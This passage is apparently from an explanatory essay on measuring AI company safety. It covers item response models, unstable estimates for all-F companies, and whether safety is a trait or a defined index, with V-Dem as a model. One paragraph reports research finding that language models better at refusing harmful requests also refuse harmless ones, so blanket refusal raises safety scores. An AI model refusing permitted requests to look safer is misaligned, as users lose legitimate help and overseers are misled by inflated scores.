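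Even with 192 language models, ordinary estimates were unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. On two of the tests, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination. When the researchers added prior assumptions that pulled extreme values towards more typical ones, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. The same method can be used with nine or sixteen companies, but the estimates would then depend much more on the prior assumptions.

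A related problem is that a company with only Fs has no finite estimate in these models, because lowering its trait value always improves the fit slightly. With yes-or-no indicators, one common repair is to add a small number of imaginary yeses and noes. For a company that satisfied none of 30 equally difficult indicators, adding half a yes and half a no gives an estimate of −4.11, and adding one of each gives −3.43 (calculated here). Choosing one amount over the other changes the estimate by three times OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

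Mistral, with five Fs and a D-, is close to this situation. A model would correctly give it a very wide uncertainty range, which is better than an average of 0.33 that looks exact. But the model couldn't recover differences within the F grade. That would take new indicators that distinguish among the weakest companies.

### Whether safety is a trait or a defined index

All these models assume that an underlying attribute causes the grades. Sijtsma and colleagues cite Borsboom's argument that a total score measures an attribute only if the attribute is a common cause of the answers. This is plausible for a test of spatial ability, because people who are better at imagining shapes get more questions right. A safety scorecard could work the same way if companies whose leaders care more about safety do more testing, publish more and protect whistleblowers as a result.

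Alternatively, the indicators may define safety instead of reflecting it. Economists often describe a household's socioeconomic status with an index of its income, education and occupation. They don't have to assume that a hidden status causes all three, and a lottery win raises the index without improving anyone's education. *The Sum Score Model* shows how researchers can treat a total score as a composite of this kind.

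The weights should depend on whether the indicators reflect a trait or define an index. An indicator unrelated to the others is a poor measure of a trait and should count for little, but it may be the most important part of an index. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection got the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power. Google has 23 points and Inflection 11, an average of 17, which is barely above the overall average of 16 (calculated here). A two-parameter model would probably give this indicator a low discrimination. Someone who thinks a safety team with the power to stop a release matters more than several published reports would want to give the indicator a high weight.

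The AI Safety Index looks more like a measure of one trait, because the companies come in nearly the same order in every domain. But a halo effect could produce the same pattern, and so could larger companies having more staff to write policies. A good model fit would not distinguish these causes, so the estimated trait might just be the company's reputation with the panel.

Research on AI models gives some reason to doubt that safety is a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one trait explained 47% of the variation in 134 models' estimated abilities on the eight tests, while three traits explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. The researchers call three traits a tentative answer because their data couldn't clearly rule out two. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that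 were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so a model could raise its average safety score just by refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers conclude that any combined score involves a choice about how to value these outcomes.

Companies may be different, but most scorecard makers seem to intend an index anyway. FLI chose its six domains because it considers each of them important, not because their grades rise and fall together. It would presumably keep existential safety even if grades there were unrelated to grades in the other five.

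V-Dem deals with this by using different methods at different stages. For each question, it uses an item response model to combine the ratings of experts who are all trying to judge the same thing. It then builds its electoral democracy index by combining components such as clean elections and freedom of association with a formula based on a theory of democracy. Half of the index comes from a weighted sum and half from a product, so strength in one component only partly makes up for failure in another. A scorecard could do the same, using a model to correct for strict and lenient reviewers within each domain and a published argument for how the domains should count towards safety.
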